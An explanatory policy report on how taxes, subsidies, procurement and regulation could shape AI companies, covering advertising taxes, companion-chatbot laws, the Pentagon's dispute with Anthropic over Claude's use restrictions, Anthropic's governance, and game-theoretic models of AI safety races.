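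Maryland adopted the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. Legislators also tried to ban companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on their bills, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the ban restricted free speech. The Progressive Policy Institute, which opposed the tax, estimated that digital advertising was saving the state's businesses and consumers $1.2–2.0 billion a year because it costs less than older kinds of advertising. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that much advertising is an arms race in which companies spend to cancel out their rivals' advertisements.

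A more modest option is to tax advertising like other purchases. ITEP, a tax research group, notes that nearly every US state has long exempted it from sales tax. Ending the exemption would raise money without singling out one industry, but a sales tax of about 6% would be too low to change anyone's business model.

### Choosing between advertising and subscriptions

The social network in the example earns $20 billion a year from advertising. The proposed tax would take half of everything above $500 million, or $9.75 billion. Suppose the company could also sell an ad-free version for $10 a month, that 15% of users would buy it, and that running costs are the same either way.

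| Business model | Revenue without the tax | Revenue after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising only | $20.0 billion | $10.25 billion |
| Advertising, with an ad-free version for sale | $18.8 billion | $10.55 billion |
| Subscriptions only | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

Without the tax, the company loses money on each subscriber, because it gives up $200 of advertising to earn $120. With the tax, that advertising is worth only $100, so the ad-free version becomes profitable. The lowest monthly price the company would accept falls from about $16.70 to about $8.30.

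But 85% of users would still see advertisements. The company would give up advertising altogether only if about 85% of users subscribed. Even the mixed model could fail if the people willing to pay are also the ones advertisers value most. If each subscriber had been worth $300 in advertising, the company would give up $150 after tax to earn $120.

So the tax would probably reduce an established social network's profits without changing its business model. It may have more effect on companies that are still deciding how to earn money. OpenAI, for example, only recently began testing advertisements and already has paying subscribers. A company in that position has less to lose by staying out of advertising, and the tax would give it a reason to do so before its engineers spend years learning to prolong conversations.

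### Design rules for companion chatbots

A tax on advertising would miss many companion chatbots, AI programs built to act as a friend or romantic partner. Their makers often charge a subscription and profit when users become attached enough to keep paying. Legislators have therefore begun to regulate the chatbots themselves.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must publish a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. People harmed by a violation can sue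 for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

An earlier draft would also have barred rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, but legislators removed that part. Companies can therefore still design a chatbot to keep a teenager talking, as long as it periodically interrupts the conversation. The protections for minors also depend on what a company knows about its users' ages, which gives it a reason not to find out.

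The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could address addictive design more directly. It consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative interfaces, addictive features and unfair personalisation, and planned in its work programme to propose the act in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so companies probably won't have to comply for several years.

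Rules apply no matter how a company earns its money, but engineers can replace a banned feature with a new one that has the same effect. A tax on advertising covers features nobody has invented yet, but it also falls on harmless ones.

### Tax breaks for data centres, whatever they run

Some governments are considering taxes on engagement-driven AI, but most help pay for the servers it runs on. A US tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full price of new servers in the first year, instead of over six tax years under the ordinary schedule. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21% federal rate therefore saves $2.1 billion in tax in the first year instead of $420 million.

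Most of that difference is timing, since the company would have received the other $1.68 billion later. If money loses 7% of its value for each year of delay, the faster deduction is worth about $230 million, or 2.3% of the price of the servers. That is a small discount on any one purchase, but the early cash matters to companies whose building plans already cost more than their operations bring in. The same law lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, which for the previous three years they had to deduct over five years.

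Neither deduction depends on what the servers or the research are for, so a company gets the same tax break for a machine that ranks videos as for one that reads X-rays. In practice the deductions favour larger companies, because a deduction saves money only for a business that owes tax. Meta can use them immediately, while a loss-making start-up that sells software to clinics has to wait until it earns a profit.

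American states also give tax breaks, usually by exempting servers from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's auditors. To qualify, a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. The state already attaches conditions to its aid, but none of them concerns how the servers are used.

Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, argues in Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment* that governments should ask more of the AI companies they support. She counts privileged access to land, water and electricity as subsidies alongside tax breaks, and says the public has in effect become a shareholder in these companies. She wants companies that seek public support to predict measurable gains in happiness and wellbeing,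 and governments to hold them to those predictions. But a data centre's effect on a region's happiness would be very hard to separate from other influences, and a company could predict a gain too small for anyone to disprove.

A duty to supply something would be easier to check. A state could limit its exemption to operators that reserve 3% of their computing time, at cost, for hospitals, universities and public agencies. Auditors would only have to confirm that those customers received the hours. Banning engagement-driven work from subsidised buildings would achieve less, because a company could run its social feed in another building and move its hospital customers into the subsidised one.

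Companies will accept conditions if the aid is large enough. When the US government subsidised chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, it required companies seeking more than $150 million to provide a childcare plan and share part of any unexpectedly high profits. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all applied. A single state has less bargaining power, since a company that dislikes Virginia's terms can build in Ohio.

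### A windfall tax and the threat to leave

In *Governing AI for the public interest* (The Jordan Times, 2025), the London economists Mariana Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti propose a digital windfall tax. AI platforms take data from the open internet, which they did not create, so Mazzucato and Valletti consider part of the resulting profit unearned. They would spend the proceeds on open-source AI and public innovation. The tax would be compulsory, unlike the windfall clause, a voluntary pledge by companies to share very large future profits.

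The essay responded to a British plan for AI that included £14 billion in commitments from technology companies. Mazzucato and Valletti complain that governments usually offer them lucrative deals without conditions, then try to repair the damage afterwards. Mazzucato adds in Gulf News' *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good* that taxing the industry after the fact is not enough and governments should shape the market from the beginning.

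They do not define a windfall or set a rate, and both would be difficult. Many AI developers still lose money. Alphabet and Meta earn large profits, but mostly from advertising and cloud computing, and their accounts do not show how much of that comes from freely available data. A tax on all unusually high profits would be simpler, but it would also apply to companies that have never trained a model.

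The usual objection is that investment would move abroad, but how much would move depends on what the government taxes. A company can train its models in another country, and can often register its patents there too, so a British tax on profits from AI development would give it a reason to leave. A tax based on where users are would give it less reason, because it can't take its British users with it. Britain's 2% digital services tax works this way, and it raised £358 million in its first year, more than the government had forecast. Mazzucato and Valletti's tax would be safer if it did the same, although it would then resemble a tax on sales more than one on windfalls.

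Foreign governments may be a bigger obstacle to such taxes than the companies. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its digital services tax, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Acemoglu and Johnson's tax would avoid this problem at first, because the United States would be taxing mostly American companies.

### Limits on military AI from staff, investors and treaties

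Governments are unlikely to tax their own armies' software. Limits on military AI have come instead from the companies that supply it, usually under pressure from their employees. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, which was using Google's software to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google withdrew its weapons promise in February 2025.

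Investors can refuse to own companies that make certain weapons, but someone else then buys the shares. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in 2021 that such exclusions changed companies' financing costs too little to affect their decisions. The largest technology companies are also hard to exclude. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended its sovereign wealth fund's ethical exclusions during a review of the rules, partly because the fund might otherwise have had to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

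A treaty could bind every supplier in the countries that joined it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at the United Nations since 2014. Many favour banning those that soldiers can't control or predict and regulating the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution for more talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. The main negotiations require consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement, and Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" could be agreeing to the use of its AI in them.

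### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

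That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law did not account for how much surveillance with AI could reveal about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

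Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk in early March, under two laws.

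The government mainly argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also warned that the company could change Claude's behaviour or disable it during a battle. He said its leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call them for permission to make an exception. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s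 Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product.

Anthropic replied that it couldn't interfere because, once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what officials ask it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

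In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. She overturned that designation and blocked the wider bans, but said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

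The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law, which was passed in 2018 and defines risk more broadly. The majority held that this law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic might be unable to turn off an installed model, but it trains the new versions that the military will need. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

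Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her view, the 2018 law targets deception and sabotage, so it does not cover a company that openly states and enforces its restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the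 Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to use Claude.

### Does a refusal reduce military AI?

So far, Anthropic's refusal has mostly changed who supplies the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break, and xAI's Grok has since taken over work in Project Maven that Claude used to do. Google's departure from the same programme in 2018 had a similar result. When several companies sell models of roughly equal quality, one company's refusal does little to reduce the military's supply of AI.

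The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic had accepted intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, so even if every rival had copied its terms, most military uses of AI would have continued, though the two it rejected might have become rarer. The Pentagon does not publish how it uses AI models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of Anthropic's replacements are now used for those two purposes.

A refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, and they had to test and install a replacement. A refusal helps if officials use the delay to reconsider, but it does harm if they rush to a less reliable model. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge, because he headed a competitor that had just lost the business.

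Refusals would matter more if the leading companies made them together, because the Pentagon would then have to develop its own model or accept the limits. Some of their staff supported this. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as did groups of investors and former military officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and Henderson warned that whichever company replaces it must also agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, executives at other companies have a strong reason to agree to those demands.

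### What Anthropic's charter does and does not bind

Most company boards expect shareholders to object when they give up profitable work on principle. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This legal status helps protect the board from lawsuits by investors who would have preferred the company to take the Pentagon's money.

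But the charter permits such a refusal without requiring it. It does not mention weapons, surveillance or advertising, and a board could decide that arming a democracy benefits humanity. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders, not users or people under surveillance, can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Experts told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which limits how some of its wealth is used but not what it sells.

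The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide a firmer check. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The directors elected by the Trust could replace a chief executive who abandoned the company's purpose.

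Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, outside shareholders have had little formal power to object. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and can elect the other three directors. New shareholders therefore can't vote to drop the company's public purpose if the founders want to keep it.

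The Trust's own power is limited. For one of its four seats, a committee of the board can reject the Trust's choice and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The same applies if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written before the share sale, presumes that the agreement governing the Trust lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. If so, nobody outside the company can say how large that majority would have to be, because the agreement is not public.

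Directors who are safe from a shareholder vote can also face financial pressure. Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). If the share price falls, new capital becomes more expensive and employees paid in stock may leave. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But he returned four days later, after staff revolted and investors objected, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

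## How an AI race works, and what investment can change in it

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and xAI took over the work. A frontier developer that spends longer on safety testing could lose its customers or its lead in the same way. Mathematical models of this pressure are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they show what makes competitors careless and how much public money would have to change those conditions to make them more careful.

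### Safety, lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, so a safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone.

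A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, the share of the payoff that a team loses when a rival wins. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

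(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A higher level would let the rival win, while a lower one would add danger without improving the leader's position. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

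In the middle row, the leader might prefer a safety level of 0.6. But the rival could then win with a level of almost 0.4 and expect a payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.4, the rival expects 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind.

A longer lead or lower enmity makes the leader more careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research toward approaches where cutting corners saves little time, though they think the technology itself largely determines how much time cutting corners saves.

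### How much shared benefits reduce enmity

If AI brings large benefits to everyone, a company or country loses less when a rival wins. The following example, which is not from Armstrong and colleagues' paper, shows how much this could help. Let G be the value every competitor gets from safe AI, whoever wins, and P the extra value only the winner gets. The winner receives G + P and the loser receives G, so e = P/(G + P). The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, or Δ(1 + G/P).

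| Case | Lead (Δ) | Shared value (G) | Winner's extra value (P) | Enmity (e) | Safety level (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Shared value doubles | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Shared value rises to 320 | 0.2 | 320 | 80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 moves from the winner to everyone | 0.2 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 60 moves from the winner to everyone | 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
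| Shared value doubles but the lead halves | 0.1 | 40 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Doubling the shared value lowers the chance of disaster only from 75% to 70%, and complete safety requires 16 times the original amount, so modest shifts of money would achieve very little. For example, suppose the winner's extra value is $800 billion and the shared value is $200 billion. One per cent of the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft is about $7 billion. If spending that money on public-benefit uses added $7 billion to the shared value, the safety level would rise from 0.25 to 0.252. If each dollar added ten dollars of shared value, the safety level would still reach only 0.27.

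Giving everyone part of the winner's prize works much better than adding new benefits, because it both raises G and lowers P. This is the reasoning behind proposals for benefit sharing. But public money can also raise P, for instance if the winning company collects most of the government's contracts. If G and P both double, enmity doesn't change.

The shared value also has to matter to the competitors. Tuberculosis software may be worth a great deal to patients, but it affects a frontier developer's choices only as far as its managers care about those patients or earn money from treating them. A government might give such benefits more weight, at least when its own citizens receive them. A benefit that would survive a disaster gives nobody a reason to be more careful, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

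Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analysed a version of this idea in which every competitor promises to donate a fraction τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d ranges from 0, if competitors value donating the money as much as keeping it, to 1, if they consider donating it as bad as a disaster. At the starting point in the table, with d at 0.4, a 10% pledge raises the safety level from 0.25 to 0.27, and complete safety requires a pledge of about 83%.

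Such a large pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.67, because a smaller prize that it is certain to receive is worth more than a full prize that it will probably destroy. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor joins, and a company that has built extremely powerful AI might be able to ignore its promise.

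### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable the teams will be. They spread the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher maximum means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. If μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
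|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two teams. With n teams, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so when μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

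The advice to subsidise new companies instead of established ones is based on research about wages and hiring. Its effect on the AI race depends on what the new companies build. A company that makes software for clinics doesn't join the race for the most capable AI. But if the subsidy turns it into another frontier developer, it may narrow the leader's advantage and make all developers less careful.

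In these examples, the risk also rises as teams learn more. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability can't tell whether a rival is close behind, so it chooses its safety level for the average case. When every team's capability is known to all, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions sharply. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

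### Races with several rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled the race as a series of rounds. In each round a company can follow safety precautions, which costs money, and move at a speed of 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed, v. Companies earn some income in every round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. A company that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

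In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If every company skips precautions, they all finish v times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. Companies as a group are therefore better off being careful if v(1 − p) is below 1. Careful behaviour spreads by itself only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1, which is a stricter condition because a careless company takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it.

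If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are setback risks of 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies are careful without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if they were all careful, but they end up careless, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would reduce welfare. However, they count only the companies' welfare, and a 30% risk that is acceptable to the companies could still be far too high for everyone else.

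Careful companies do better in a long race, where regular income matters more than the final prize. A government could in principle make a short race more like a long one by buying useful products. But in the main example, the prize averages 100 per round while income is only 4, so income would have to grow 25-fold to match it. Faster companies also receive a larger share of the income, so public purchasing could reward carelessness unless the government buys only from companies that take precautions.

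A later study, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), modeled a race in which careful companies could influence their rivals. A careful company could slow a careless one, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or help another careful one by sharing staff and knowledge. Either choice also slowed the company that made it. Sanctions generally worked better where companies would otherwise be too careless, even when they slowed the careful company a lot. But when the risk was low, sanctions that slowed the rival a lot and the careful company only a little also discouraged fast development.

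Rewards avoided that problem, but they worked well only when they helped the recipient much more than they cost the giver. Han and colleagues therefore favour sanctions for technologies already known to be dangerous, and rewards when the danger is still unclear. A tax break for data centres would be a reward of this kind if companies had to pass an independent safety audit to receive it. A grant for hospital software is not, because the company receives it however it behaves in the race.

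### When subsidised computing makes AI safer

Most computing subsidies have no safety conditions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. In the model, better performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, and θ is the strength of this effect. α and β are how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute. If a company doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ).

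Cheaper compute for everyone improves safety only when θ is below α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, doubling the compute improves the odds of a safe outcome by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. Whether real AI systems meet this condition is uncertain, because researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. The faster US tax deduction for servers is worth only about 2.3% of their price, so by this reasoning its effect on safety is probably small in either direction.

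A subsidy for one company can make matters worse by intensifying the competition. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the other companies can no longer keep up and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the company cares only about winning. If it also wants more advanced AI for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on performance. A very large subsidy would also leave one company in control of the technology, a danger the model doesn't include.

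Government help for the most careful developer can also backfire. A small subsidy puts pressure on its rivals, which may cut their precautions by more than the favoured company improves its own. Jensen and colleagues find a clear case for helping the more cautious company only if its rival believes that safety is extremely easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. They solved the model by computer for selected values, so these findings are patterns rather than proofs.

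The effect of a subsidy also depends on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. When there are few companies, giving each of them more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe, but above a certain number, it raises the risk. In the crowded race, companies keep going even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that a rival caused, as Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

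Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her co-authors also find that a public AI project that puts safety first could encourage private companies to be more cautious. But the project would probably have to be a serious competitor. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is probably too far behind the best commercial models to change their developers' plans.

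### How the models apply to real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced their support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the four leaders meant it, they face a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues list conditions for cooperation that would make this problem easier to solve.

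One condition for easing the race is that a company loses little if it holds back and its rivals don't. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that such losses can be large. A government could reduce them by continuing to pay a supplier that delays a new model for safety reasons. Spending the same money on hospital software would not change what a company loses by delaying.

Companies must also gain little from cheating, meaning that P in the illustration above must be small. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that moves first can benefit from patents and secrecy, from customers who find it hard to switch, and from early access to scarce chips and researchers. A long, exclusive contract makes being first more valuable, while a public hospital system that can easily move its data gives a slower developer a chance to win the contract later. How a government buys AI may therefore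 affect the race more than whether the AI is for hospitals or tax offices.

Competitors are also more likely to cooperate when they would gain a lot from mutual restraint and lose a lot if everyone cheated. The models usually assume that these losses come from a disaster that ruins every competitor. A company that expects to escape the worst of a disaster has less reason to cooperate, and public money for useful products does not change that.

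Trust matters most when companies could settle into either careful or careless behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game in which two companies each choose to be always careful or always careless. If the setback risk for an always-careless company is between about 52% and 92%, each company does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects its rival to do.

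Independent testing could help companies form more accurate expectations. If so, the £120 million Britain is adding to its AI Security Institute might do more to ease the race than a larger sum for hospital software. But a safety test doesn't show how fast a company is moving. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan (2026) therefore concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

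### Repeated contests

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once and the race has one winner. Real companies release new models every few months and can respond to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. Their model includes a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public institutions and advances at a steady rate g. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company passes that threshold.

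Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability exceeds the safety threshold. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed regardless of what happens is not a stable strategy. Between these values, either racing or restraint can last.

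Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the companies' maximum speed. Restraint is possible once λ reaches 0.5. If safety advances at 90% of their maximum speed, restraint becomes possible at 0.1, because a company gains much less by racing ahead of the threshold. Public money for safety research could therefore ease the race in a way that money for medical software can't, provided it speeds up safety more than it speeds up AI in general.

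Making rivals' success less harmful can have the opposite effect. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, the companies hold back only if the risk is at least 0.75, instead of 0.5. Both companies profit more when they advance together, so they lose more by waiting. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always reduces the danger, but in their model nobody gains from having AI sooner except by beating a rival. If the shared benefits of AI are large and immediate, they could make competitors more impatient as well as less hostile.

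In a race with a single decision, knowing that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners, but when companies compete repeatedly and can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress helps deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide a new model for longer, because a company that breaks an understanding with its rivals can build a larger lead before they respond. Transparency is therefore more useful if companies have agreed on what they will do when one of them speeds up.

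### Several prizes and uncertain victory

The first company to arrive doesn't always earn the most. One company might lead in medicine and another in programming, or customers might switch to a better model that arrives later. Gan models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In his main scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

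If a head start mattered half as much, the companies would take about 29 months and the risk would fall to 49%. Policies that make switching suppliers easier could therefore ease the race without subsidizing any company. By contrast, if every company had to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would still be about 54%, because the companies would race faster.

Gan's formulas also give a second estimate of the effect of shared value. Each company has a business worth B whoever wins, and the winner gets a prize worth 3B. In the main scenario, a company accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, his measure of total danger, by at least 8.3 percentage points. If B doubled and the prize stayed the same, a reduction of about 5.8 points would be enough. The chance of catastrophe would then be between 53% and 75%. This could be a larger improvement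 than in the illustration with G and P, but it would require doubling the value of every frontier developer's business, which is far more than the programmes described so far could do.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the value of a head start so that companies would race at the assumed speed. When he assumed a 25% risk at full speed, competition for the prize accounted for an average of 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

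Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Public support for open-source AI doesn't achieve this while the leading companies keep their research private. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, which he leaves out of the model. Competition between countries may ease in other ways. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that are unsure whether racing would bring victory, and argues that self-interest could lead them to accept a moratorium.

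### Misjudged risk

Most of these models assume that competitors know how dangerous their choices are. Real companies have to guess, and those that underestimate the danger will tend to move fastest. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies could keep holding back at a true risk of 0.6, but if both believed the risk was 0.4, neither would see a reason to. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change their behaviour without changing the prize.

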